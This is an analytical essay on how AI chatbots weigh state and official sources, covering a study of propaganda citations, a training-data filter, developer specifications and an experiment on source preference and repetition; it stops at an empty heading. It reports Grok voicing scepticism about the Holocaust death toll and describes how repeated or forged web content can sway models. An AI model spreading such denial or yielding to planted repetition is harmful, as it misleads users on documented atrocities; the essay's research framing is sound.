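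For each conflict, the team wrote roughly 20 neutral questions on news, history and policy, then reworded them to favour each side. "What territory has Russia captured in the past month?" became "What territory has Russia liberated in the past month?" in the pro-Russian version. The team ended each prompt with "Cite your sources." and entered it in a new chat so that earlier answers couldn't affect the response.

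The chatbot cited at least one "state-aligned" source in 57 per cent of responses. FDD uses that term for outlets that follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. Pravda and the Russian state agency TASS appeared in answers to 20 per cent of the neutral questions on Ukraine. China Daily, which belongs to the Communist Party's propaganda department, appeared in answers to 20 per cent of the questions on Taiwan, and Turkey's Anadolu Agency in answers to 37 per cent of those on Gaza. Al Jazeera, which is funded mostly by Qatar's government, was the most cited of these outlets. When the team asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, although no Pravda page appeared in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search.

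Siskind attributes this to access. Leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. She cites a survey by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, which found that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. State outlets are free, publish a great deal and let the crawlers in. Her explanation is plausible, and the two most cited sites, Wikipedia and Congress.gov, are also free. But her team didn't test it, for instance by comparing free and paywalled newspapers from the same country. If she is right, an AI company could also improve its citations by paying independent newspapers for access, without needing a list of state outlets.

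It is easy to read too much into the 57 per cent figure, because a chatbot can cite a source without accepting its claim. In one of FDD's examples, ChatGPT said that more than half of Gaza was under Israeli control. It linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline put 70 per cent of Gaza in "no-go zones" and to a page that put 81 per cent in militarised zones or under displacement orders. Siskind worries that people who follow the links to check an answer will find something more extreme than the answer itself. That concern is fair, but ChatGPT repeated neither figure, and the three numbers measure different things.

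Because every prompt included a request for sources, the study can't show how often people see such links in ordinary use. About two-thirds of the questions were slanted, and a search for news from "liberated Mariupol" will find pages that use that phrase. FDD's own experts assigned all the labels, and their list goes beyond the media to include Kremlin.ru, Chinese embassies and China's constitution. One neutral question was about Russia's stated justifications for the invasion, and a chatbot that rightly cited the Kremlin in reply would have added to the 57 per cent.

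The result also depends on Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited 52 per cent of the time. If both percentages are shares of the same responses, the share that cited another state-aligned source could be from 5 to 57 per cent.

Siskind's team also ran questions through the API, which software developers use to reach a model. Al Jazeera appeared for 45 per cent of Gaza questions there, compared with 70 per cent in the chat products, and Pravda appeared about a fifth as often as it had in those products. Siskind has no firm explanation for the gap. If the search tools around the model account for it, companies could change these results without retraining the model. They may already have done so, because the products were changing while the team collected its data and all three companies have since released newer models.

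A smaller test supports the same conclusion. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists asked the free versions of five chatbots four questions containing Kremlin messages. Four of the five chatbots cited Russian-funded channels or sites that spread Kremlin narratives.

Siskind wants each AI company to build an index of state-aligned outlets with help from regional experts. The index would be based on who owns an outlet, whether its editors are independent and how free the press is in its home country. Companies would rank listed outlets lower, "especially when independent sources exist", and label them in citations, but she doesn't ask them to delete anything from their training data. She also wants the US Office of Management and Budget to require companies that sell AI to federal agencies to explain how their systems choose citations and to undergo tests for bias towards state-aligned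 media. Her third recommendation is to teach media literacy alongside AI skills.

The proviso about independent sources matters because it lets a model use the state's account when there is no other. The purchasing rule is more awkward because it would give one government some influence over how AI companies rank other governments' media.

### TildeOpen's filter

Tilde went further than FDD recommends and filtered state propaganda out of its training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the model, which has 30 billion parameters and is built for 34 European languages. As far as they know, nobody had previously filtered training data in this way.

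They first used public and custom blacklists to drop whole websites in every language. The lists covered outlets under European Union sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites blocked by Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council (NEPLP). The remaining Russian text included strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team sorted it into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that often occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 per cent of Russian documents.

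Bergmanis and colleagues give two main reasons. Russia runs a large operation to spread propaganda on the open web, apparently aimed in part at language models. Russian law also punishes public opposition to the war and restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Because the law suppresses other views, Russian web text on these subjects leans towards the permitted one, and a model trained on it could learn that view as normal. Their reasoning extends the argument about a controlled press to most of what a country publishes online.

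Nobody has shown that the filter worked. The team tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation. They didn't train a second model on unfiltered text for comparison, because training at this scale costs too much. They also didn't check systematically for political bias, and they warn that the model may still sometimes produce Russian propaganda. Tilde (2025) nevertheless advertised TildeOpen as a model that "adds safeguards against Russian disinformation".

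The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a suitable test, in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, without web search. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also did well. If Bergmanis and colleagues are right that their filter was the first of its kind, other developers have probably found different ways to make models resist these narratives. TildeOpen would need some further training before it could be tested fairly, because the released model, as Tilde notes, doesn't yet follow instructions.

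### Trusting one state to exclude another

Tilde excluded Russian state sources partly by deferring to Latvian officials. The five members of NEPLP, the Latvian regulator, are elected by the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, according to NEPLP's *How the Council is constituted*. In March 2022 the parliament let the regulator restrict websites that threaten national security or public order, as Saeima (2022) reports. Because the criterion is danger, even an accurate website can be restricted. In a statement carried by RBC-Ukraine, the regulator described this power as a tool for restricting freedom of expression.

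Latvia's list of blocked websites had grown to 413 by August 2025, according to *Latvia blocks ten more websites spreading Russian propaganda* (2025) from European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site unrelated to the Pravda network. The list includes council.gov.ru, the site of the upper house of Russia's parliament (Odessa Journal, *Latvia has blocked a number of websites for spreading Russian propaganda*). It also includes banki.ru, a personal finance portal that the regulator blocked after a letter from another state authority (BB.LV, *NEPLP found another 12 Russian websites with propaganda and closed access*, 2025).

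The regulator now blocks non-Russian outlets too. In May 2026 it blocked two sites of teleSUR, a broadcaster based in Venezuela, over their coverage of the war in Ukraine, according to BB.LV's *Access to Two More Websites with Pro-Russian Content Closed in Latvia* (2026). A developer who copied the list today would also lose teleSUR's reporting on Latin America.

Sites can also leave the list for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Inbox.lv reports that the regulator told internet providers to unblock many sites because the law allowed it to block them for only two years. One of the sites was under sanctions, and the regulator's chairman attributed its inclusion to "human error". Since June 2026, the regulator has been able to renew some of these blocks before they expire (Bondarev, 2026, *Amendment to the Electronic Mass Media Law*).

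Bergmanis and colleagues present the exclusions as a legal obligation and write that the Latvian regulator's decisions bind the whole European Union. The descriptions from the Saeima and Bondarev don't support that claim, since both concern access to websites available in Latvia. A rule that makes internet providers block a site doesn't obviously oblige a developer to delete the site's old pages from a dataset. The sanctions do apply across the Union, but they prohibit broadcasting and distributing certain outlets' content, and they didn't require Tilde to drop Russian documents about history. In his own article, Bergmanis makes the more modest claim that the regulator's list made exclusion "easy". He adds that the team often had to make judgement calls. Pro-Russian Serbian media were harder to handle because nobody in the EU had banned them.

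Deferring to Latvia's regulator is safer than deferring to Russia's because Latvian voters can replace the parliament that elects its members, the regulator's list of sites is public, and journalists can report its mistakes. But Tilde still deferred to the regulator by relying on its judgment when dropping the listed sites.

### Objections

Filtering can remove the evidence of what a government claims. Supporters of filtering reply that independent journalists regularly quote officials, so a model can still learn what the Russian government says, usually with attribution. This is true of major speeches, but less true of the text of a decree, the record of a parliamentary debate, or a regional ministry's admission that its own officers shot someone. A model may also need to have read a state narrative to recognise it when a user repeats it, although nobody has tested this on TildeOpen.

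A worse problem with Tilde's topic filter is that it can remove the Russian texts most likely to contradict the government. A developer who deletes Russian documents because they are about war or LGBT people can discard the work of exile newspapers, human rights groups and gay Russians writing about their own lives along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that their filter may lose cultural nuance, such as discussion on forums, but losing dissenting reporting seems more serious.

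Filtering may also leave too little text in some languages. Russian has enough, since TildeOpen's training data still held more than 70 billion Russian tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with fewer than 10 billion in Latvian. But Turkmenistan has no independent press, so a developer who dropped its state media would be left mainly with exile outlets, religious texts and whatever Turkmen speakers write online. The developer could keep the state papers' articles on farming and sport, which teach the language fairly safely, even if supporters of filtering are right that a model trained on more propaganda would only learn to repeat it fluently. If the model writes poor Turkmen, Turkmen speakers may instead use whatever their government provides.

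A list can also favor the developer's own side. FDD's list includes Chinese embassies and WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, but no official bodies of the United States, Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan, even though Congress.gov was the second most cited source in the study. FDD's defenders can point out that newspapers in those places are free to contradict officials, and that the list includes outlets from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey and Singapore, all of which have close ties to Washington. These points answer much of the charge of bias. But in wartime, reporters in a democracy may be unable to check what their own army says about the front, so a free press is not enough to make the army's statements reliable.

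Tilde's defence of filtering only Russian by topic is weaker. Bergmanis and colleagues say their other languages come from countries where people can express many viewpoints, but those languages include Hungarian and Turkish. Hungary's government reportedly controlled hundreds of outlets, and Siskind describes the Turkish media, with rare exceptions, as a public relations arm of the president.

### Removing, down-ranking and labelling

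These drawbacks depend heavily on how a developer uses its list. For example, the list might include the interior ministry that banned gatherings "in response to the armed riots of Sunday night".

If the developer removed the ministry's site from the training data, the model may have little information about the country's earlier decrees, and neither the model nor the user can tell what is missing. Restoring the text requires training the model again, so mistakes in the list are hard to correct. FDD's list includes the *South China Morning Post* and Channel News Asia. People dispute whether they belong there, but deleting them would remove a great deal of reporting on Asia. But removal, unlike the other two methods, can affect the answers a model gives without searching.

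If the ministry's page is down-ranked, the model first reads what an exile newspaper or a lawyers' association has written about what happened on Sunday, but it can still find the ministry's account if there is no other. This suits languages with few independent sources. But a fixed penalty would also push down the text of the decree when someone asks what it bans, so the penalty should depend on the question. Users can't see a ranking, which makes it easy for a company to favour its own side, but outsiders can check for this by counting citations, as FDD did.

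Labelling state-controlled sources keeps all the evidence and shows the reader a judgement she can dispute. It also does the least harm when the list of such sources is wrong. But a label helps only people who look at the sources, and it doesn't change the answer. If the answer presents the armed riots as fact, a link marked "state-controlled" doesn't correct that, so the answer still has to attribute the claim to the ministry.

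Removal is easiest to justify for sites that only copy other sources. A developer can delete a Pravda site's reprint of a TASS report without losing any record of what Russian officials claim, as long as the original stays in the collection. The Latvian regulator's list mixes propaganda sites with official ones, such as the site of Russia's upper house, so a developer who wants to keep the originals has to check the list site by site.

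## The case for weighing each claim on its evidence

A developer who goes through a blocklist and keeps a parliament's records but drops the propaganda sites already distinguishes among one state's sources. Supporters of the third position would go further and judge each claim separately. They argue that no office should be believed on every subject, because the reliability of its statements can vary. A model should ask what the source was in a position to know, what it gains if people believe the claim, and who could safely contradict it. If the model can't check the claim, it should attribute it to the source.

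After the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, the Chinese government published its magnitude and, a year later, the number of pupils who had died or gone missing. Seismometers in many countries had recorded the shock, so foreign scientists would have caught a false magnitude almost at once, and officials had little to gain from publishing one. There was good reason to doubt the pupil count. Many of the pupils had been in schools that collapsed, and parents blamed shoddy building work and corrupt local officials. Tan Zuoren, an activist who was compiling his own list of the dead, went to prison for five years on a charge of inciting subversion. Yet the official figure of 5,335 was close to the count made by volunteers organised by the artist Ai Weiwei, who went from family to family and collected about 5,200 names. It was reasonable to withhold belief in the official count until there was independent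 evidence for it, but rejecting it just because it came from the state would have meant discarding a roughly accurate figure.

Weighing a claim on its evidence includes considering who makes it. If later audits have confirmed a statistics office's figures for thirty years, that record is strong evidence for its next figure. A model that weighs evidence will give the same answer about a Norwegian tax threshold as a model that defers to official sources. The two models differ when new evidence appears, such as a leaked memo showing that the statistics office changed its method before an election. In the earlier calculation, the model has to estimate a new likelihood ratio for each claim, using the source's record as one of the inputs.

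The strongest argument for discounting official sources instead is that they leave things out. A model that checks a state agency's sentences one at a time will miss that the agency didn't mention injured protesters. The model can do better if it also considers what a full account would contain. It could then write that the ministry gave a figure for injured police but none for protesters, and that reporters could not enter the hospitals. But this only works if the model detects the gap, which is harder than checking a sentence.

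### What developers have written

Anthropic comes close to adopting this position in *Claude’s Constitution*, where the honesty standards allow Claude's confidence to conflict with official bodies. The company also wants Claude to admit what it doesn't know, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". On political topics, it asks for factual accuracy, neutral rather than loaded words, and multiple perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A ministry's denial should not be enough to break an empirical consensus, because any government could then turn a massacre into an open question by denying it.

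Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The clause about official bodies could therefore affect which of two draft answers training favours, though it is one clause in a very long document.

Under OpenAI's (2025) rule "Assume an objective point of view", answers to factual questions should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there are several significant views, the model should describe them fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give the best arguments for each. On sensitive subjects it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing someone. This comes close to requiring attribution, since a model could use the word "terrorists" only as the ministry's description. OpenAI also says that refusing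 to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be open about what they do and don't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its firmer standards. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have told ChatGPT they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. By the same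 reasoning, a supporter of the Iranian government and an Iranian exile should get the same death toll.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He mainly complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older Tiananmen Square example has the same weakness. Decades of testimony and photographs have established what happened in Beijing in 1989, so the example gives a model little guidance for the day after a crackdown, when the evidence may be one ministry bulletin and a few blurred videos.

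OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This rules out one way OpenAI could make ChatGPT defer to a government. Like the company's promises about local versions, it doesn't cover an assistant that a ministry builds on OpenAI's model.

In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a system prompt that described its chatbot, Grok, as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The prompt rules out blind deference but includes no method for weighing a ministry's claim against anyone else's.

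None of these passages names a government that a model should trust or doubt. OpenAI's rule leaves the model to decide which sources are reliable, and a national health ministry would pass many ordinary tests of reliability. Anthropic says that it may use some of its guidelines mainly in training without publishing them broadly. Its guidance on weighting search results, if it issues any, could be among these, and outsiders might then never see the rule that matters most for official sources. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticises the constitution's section on Anthropic's guidelines as very brief and abstract.

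Anthropic gives Claude questions for judging whether a government or anyone else holds power legitimately: whether the process was fair, whether elections, courts and a free press can check the power, and whether its holders act openly. A model could use the same questions to estimate how safely people can contradict a ministry, but Anthropic wrote them to help Claude decide whose projects to assist. Legitimacy is also a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true, since a military junta may publish accurate rainfall figures and an elected government may lie about a war.

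### Institutions that already weigh official statements

In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), the US Supreme Court had to decide how much weight to give a Chinese ministry's account of Chinese law. American buyers of vitamin C had accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing export prices. The manufacturers replied that Chinese law required them to, and China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting them. The ministry was very well placed to know, since it supervised the export regime. A federal appeals court had held that American judges had to defer to a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law when that government took part in the case.

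The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges owe such a statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. Its weight depends on how clear, thorough and well supported it is, on its context and purpose, and on how transparent the foreign legal system is. Judges should also consider the issuing body's authority and whether the statement fits the government's earlier positions. The buyers challenged the ministry's statement on several of these points, saying that the ministry had cited no written rule ordering the manufacturers to agree on prices, and that China had told the World Trade Organization it gave up export administration of vitamin C at the end of 2001.

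A ministry's statements are usually most useful when they explain its own rules, so the decision weakens the case for deference. If judges need not accept a ministry's reading of its own law, a model has even less reason to accept a ministry's account of a shooting. Judges can still agree with a ministry after weighing its statement. When the appeals court reconsidered the case in 2021, it again found that Chinese law had required the conduct, and it ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit. One of the three judges dissented, though all three had the same documents and the same list of considerations, so critics can fairly cite the case as an example of how unpredictable weighing can be.

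Wikipedia's volunteer editors work less formally and cover far more sources. They keep a public list of outlets whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, and they often rate the same outlet differently by subject. They treat Xinhua as generally reliable for the Chinese government's positions and for routine facts, but not where the government may have a reason to use it for propaganda. Editors who must use it on such topics should name it in the text. In the entry on China Daily, they warn that a detail isn't necessarily false because the paper leaves it out, which addresses part of the omission problem.

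Editors take less trouble with outlets they have "deprecated", such as Russia's RT, Iran's Press TV and China's Global Times. Articles should generally not cite these except in narrow cases, such as for what the outlet says about itself. So Wikipedia combines weighing with discounting, and nearly bans outlets whose records are so bad that checking each article would waste people's time. A language model could do the same, but it may have only a few seconds, and its user sees only the result. Wikipedia's editors argue over an outlet in public, sometimes for weeks, and anyone can read the discussion and reopen it.

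Asylum officials regularly have to weigh claims on their evidence, because they must decide whether someone would face persecution at home, and the government accused of persecution often controls much of the information. The European Union's Qualification Directive of 2011 required them to consider a country's laws and "the manner in which they are applied". The state's own gazette can show what the laws are, but officials need other sources to learn how they are applied. Under the EU asylum agency's research methodology, researchers ask who is providing the information, why, how they obtained it and when. They should also look for corroboration and trace claims to their origin, so that they don't count five reports that copy a sixth as six independent sources.

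The European Court of Human Rights set out similar considerations in *NA. v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which concerned a Tamil man whom Britain wanted to return to Sri Lanka. It said judges should consider a source's independence, reliability and objectivity, how serious its investigation was, and whether other sources support it. They should also consider whether the author had a presence in the country and could report from there. On its own, that last test would favour governments, which have officials throughout the country and can keep investigators out. But the court added that it would not disregard a report merely because its author had relied on informants and had not visited the area.

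### Counting the dead in Iran, January 2026

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. The killing was heaviest on 8 and 9 January 2026, when the government had cut off the internet. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch verified videos of security forces firing on protesters.

On 21 January state television announced an official death toll of 3,117. Officials described 2,427 of the dead, including members of the security forces, as innocent, and the other 690 as terrorists and rioters. On 1 February the president's office published a list of 2,986 names, 131 fewer than the official toll.

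The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), which Iranian activists run from the United States, collects reports of deaths from contacts inside Iran and tries to confirm each one before adding it to its total. By late February 2026 it had confirmed 7,007 deaths: 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 207 members of government forces and 76 civilians who were not protesting. It was still reviewing another 11,744 reports. In January, *Time* magazine had cited two unnamed senior health ministry officials who said that as many as 30,000 people might have died on 8 and 9 January alone. No list of victims supports that figure.

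The Iranian government was in the best position to count the dead, because it controls the morgues and the death register. It also had strong reasons to keep the number low and to call many of the dead terrorists, and people inside the country could contradict it only at great risk. Its figure of 3,117 is therefore excellent evidence that at least about that many people died, since a government has little reason to invent victims of its own crackdown, but weak evidence that the toll was no higher.

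HRANA also has an interest in the result. Its staff oppose the government, and it has received money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. In a communications blackout, its contacts might report the same person twice under different spellings. They might also miss a great many deaths. For the official total to be complete, HRANA would have to be wrong about at least

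7,007 − 3,117 = 3,890 deaths,

which is 3,890 / 7,007, or about 56 per cent of the cases it had confirmed. That would be an extraordinary rate of error for a group that was holding back more reports than it had accepted.

The government's list of names could also help outsiders estimate how many deaths both counts missed. Demographers use a method called *capture–recapture*, which compares two incomplete lists. If one list has *a* names, the other has *b*, and *m* names appear on both, then the estimated total is

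total ≈ (a × b) / m.

The reasoning is that if HRANA's list contains half of the people on the government's list, it probably contains about half of all the dead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,493 of the government's 2,986 names also appeared among HRANA's 7,007 cases. The estimate would be

(2,986 × 7,007) / 1,493 ≈ 14,000 deaths.

If all 2,986 names appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 7,007. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. People whose families were too frightened to talk to anyone may be missing from both lists, which would make the estimate too low. The government may have recorded dead policemen whom HRANA's contacts never heard about, which would make it too high. Still, a developer who had removed the Iranian government's publications as propaganda would have lost one of the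 two lists the calculation needs.

If a user asks how many people died, a model that defers to Iranian officials would answer, "The unrest killed 3,117 people, 690 of them terrorists and rioters." It would repeat as fact both the government's number and its description of the dead.

A model that discounts state-controlled sources might answer, "At least 7,007 people were killed, according to HRANA." This is much better, but it leaves out that the government has admitted to more than 3,000 deaths. That admission is useful to a reader who distrusts exile groups, because she can't dismiss it as enemy propaganda.

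A model that weighs each claim could write: "Iranian security forces killed thousands of people. The government acknowledges 3,117 deaths, including members of its own forces. HRANA, a US-based activist group that checks individual cases, had confirmed 7,007 by late February 2026 and was reviewing 11,744 more reports, so the true total is probably well above the official one. Some estimates reach 30,000, but they come from anonymous officials. The government calls 690 of the dead terrorists and rioters, but outsiders have been unable to check this."

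The third answer is the longest and may irritate a user who wanted one number. A shorter version could say that the best-documented count is at least 7,000 deaths and that the government admits to 3,117.

### Where weighing can go wrong

Models may judge evidence badly. In May 2025, the same month that xAI published its instruction to be sceptical, Grok told a user on X that mainstream sources "claim" Nazi Germany murdered around six million Jews, and that it was sceptical of such figures "without primary evidence". The Holocaust is among the best-documented crimes in history. A later post from Grok's account blamed a programming error, and nobody has shown that the instruction caused the answer. But supporters of deference can reasonably say that they fear answers like this one, because some models will make terrible mistakes if developers tell them to judge death tolls for themselves.

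Anthropic gives several reasons for Claude to be cautious about acting drastically on its own judgement, such as by reporting a suspected fraud to the authorities. Claude often has limited context and can't always check claims or consult anyone. People may deliberately deceive it, and it can repeat an error across many conversations. These reasons also apply to factual answers. Someone could upload a forged hospital register or post false reports of a massacre on a dozen websites, and a model that was ready to overrule officials would be a good target.

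A model that defers to official sources can still be deceived, because the government can mislead it without forging anything. A model can instead weigh evidence cautiously, requiring stronger evidence to contradict a statistics office with a good record than to contradict a ministry that has just expelled the press. When it is unsure, it can attribute a claim to its source. Experiments are needed to find out whether a cautious model makes fewer mistakes than a deferring one, and the answer may differ between models.

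Case-by-case weighing is also hard for outsiders to audit. An auditor can check in minutes whether a model follows the rule "report what the electoral commission certifies". Anthropic concedes that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. It says rules make the most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. All of those conditions could apply to claims about a massacre, yet Anthropic generally prefers judgement. OpenAI likewise argues that explicit guidance reduces variation across similar prompts, but neither company has a specific rule for a disputed death toll.

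Researchers have begun to automate this kind of audit. *SpecEval* (2025) extracts statements from a developer's published specification, generates prompts to test each one, and uses models to judge whether the answers comply. It focuses on whether a company's specification, its model's answers and its own model's verdicts on those answers agree. OpenAI has also released a test suite, designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Both approaches could catch a model that refuses to discuss a crackdown, but they are less likely to catch one that has absorbed a state narrative, because a judge from the same company may have learned from the same text. If both models have learned the state's claim that the crowd was armed, the judge will pass an answer that repeats it.

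An auditor could learn more about whether a model defers to official sources by keeping a ministry's statement fixed and changing the other evidence. When the auditor adds a hospital register or a video, the model's confidence in the statement should change, and by roughly the same amount whether the government is an ally or a rival of the developer's home country. This takes much longer than checking whether the model follows a rule. But an auditor who checks only whether a model repeats certified results would give full marks to a model that said Maduro won the most votes in Venezuela.

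Constant attribution causes a different kind of error. "The ministry says that the crowd was armed, while a human rights group says that police fired on unarmed people" presents the two claims as equally supported, even if forty videos support one and none support the other. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. International courts have ruled it a genocide, and investigators have identified nearly 7,000 of the victims by DNA. If a model wrote "Bosniak groups say that thousands were killed, which some Serb officials dispute", the sentence would be literally true, but a reader who knew nothing else would think that the question was open.

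On paper, the developers rule this out. Where there is no valid opposing perspective, OpenAI wants plain answers "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty. Wikipedia's neutrality policy also warns editors against stating facts as opinions or opinions as facts.

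A model therefore needs a way to decide when to state a claim as fact instead of attributing it. One workable test is whether several kinds of evidence with separate origins agree, such as bodies, videos and witnesses who never met, while the party that disputes the claim offers only a denial. The claim that a massacre took place at Srebrenica easily meets this test. The claim that Iranian security forces killed protesters in large numbers also meets it, so a model should state that as fact, but it should still attribute the death tolls of 3,117, 7,007 and 30,000 to their sources.

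## Whether models already trust officials more, and can tell governments apart

A model may favour official sources even if its developer writes no rule about them. This preference would do little harm if the model trusted Norway's interior ministry more than Belarus's, but a good deal of harm if it trusted all ministries equally. Researchers have measured the general preference for officials fairly well but have hardly tested whether it varies by government.

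### A birth date from two sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models and read off exact probabilities.

A model's training may already have covered real facts and real newspapers, so the researchers used fictional ones. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a building's capacity, to another plausible value. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They also invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users to serve as sources.

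One of the fictional people is Sarah Kim. Suppose the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986, and a social media user gives it as 14 August 1987. The model sees both descriptions as tables and has to answer A or B. Nothing in the prompt except the sources favours either date.

The source-preference score is the change in an answer's probability once the sources are attached:

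score = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here A is the registry's date, and the following numbers are invented. Without sources, the model puts a probability of 0.44 on A and 0.36 on B, and the rest on other words. Counting only the two answers, A gets

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.36) = 0.55.

With the sources attached, A gets 0.70, so the score is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in the registry's favour. Many models also tend to pick either the first table or the second, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. If attaching the sources raises the registry's date from 0.40 to 0.51 when its table comes second, the score for that order is 0.11 and the average across both orders is 0.13.

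Every model gave more weight to a claim with a source than to one without. When two types of source disagreed, the models overall favored governments, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

The models' rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.74 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W is based on the total of the ranks that the 13 models give each type of source. Identical rankings would produce totals of 13, 26, 39 and 52, while no overall agreement would make all four totals 32.5. W is the sum of the totals' squared distances from 32.5, divided by its maximum of 845. When Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions, relabelled the answers and made the sources less prominent, W stayed between 0.66 and 0.83.

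A high W means the models agree on the order, but the differences between sources can still be small. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency over an unsourced claim by 29.6 points, but favoured it over a social media user by only 3.4.

A careful person with only these two sources would also prefer the registry, since registries record births and this one has no reason to lie about Sarah Kim's. The study therefore shows that models lean towards officials when they have no other evidence, which is weaker than deference. Showing deference would have required adding other evidence and finding that the answer didn't change.

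The models showed some overconfidence. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although two tables alone can't settle a birth date. OLMo-2 32B gave it an average probability of 0.2 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B's average fell from 59.4 per cent when the tables had no sources to 45.8 per cent when they had them. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the source types in the same order as they had without the option.

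Asking a model whom it trusts is a poor substitute for this kind of test. The researchers also asked the models questions such as "Who would you consider a more credible informant?" without showing them any conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but significantly stronger. In another 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction.

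### What repetition does

Models' preference for government sources is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues tested a table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media. When two users made the conflicting claim in separate tables, all 13 models switched to the users' version, and the score moved by 33.9 points on average. When one user's table appeared twice, the score moved by 30.0 points, although the second copy added no evidence. When a single table named both users at the top, the score moved by only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government's version.

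The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it. They should do nearly the opposite, because a second witness can add evidence that another copy of the same text can't.

In a state with a controlled press, many newspapers print the same state agency reports. A search may return several copies of one report as separate documents, much like the separate tables that influenced the models most. Compulsory reprints add no evidence, but a model may count them as evidence anyway. The government's claim would then benefit from both its official source and its repetition. Schuster and colleagues didn't test that combination, because the claims they repeated came from social media or had no source.

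The models also favoured newspapers with larger print runs and accounts with more followers. When the researchers presented the same large numbers as article IDs, the preference disappeared, so large numbers alone didn't cause it. A government can raise its own papers' circulation by making public offices subscribe.

Repetition can also work against officials who are right. If a few dozen accounts post the same false polling hours, they could outweigh an honest electoral office that publishes the correct hours once. Supporters of deference can fairly cite this result to argue for a firm rule on such questions.

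Telling the models that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent.

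The same training leaves the preference for government in place. Gemma's preference for a government agency over a social media user grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points. If a developer applied this training to news from an authoritarian state, the model would give less weight to the state's reprints but as much weight as before, or more, to the ministry's own statement. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, though they note that outside interests can capture them.

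Silverbine Heights has no president, parliament or newspapers that could expose its registry, so the study can't show whether models believe an Iranian ministry less than a Norwegian one. Real names might well change the order. The researchers cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines, even though *Pravda* was an institution and Oppenheimer was an individual. The study was also in English, used newspaper names based on American ones, and tested models from 2024 and 2025 that answered without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

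### The author's country

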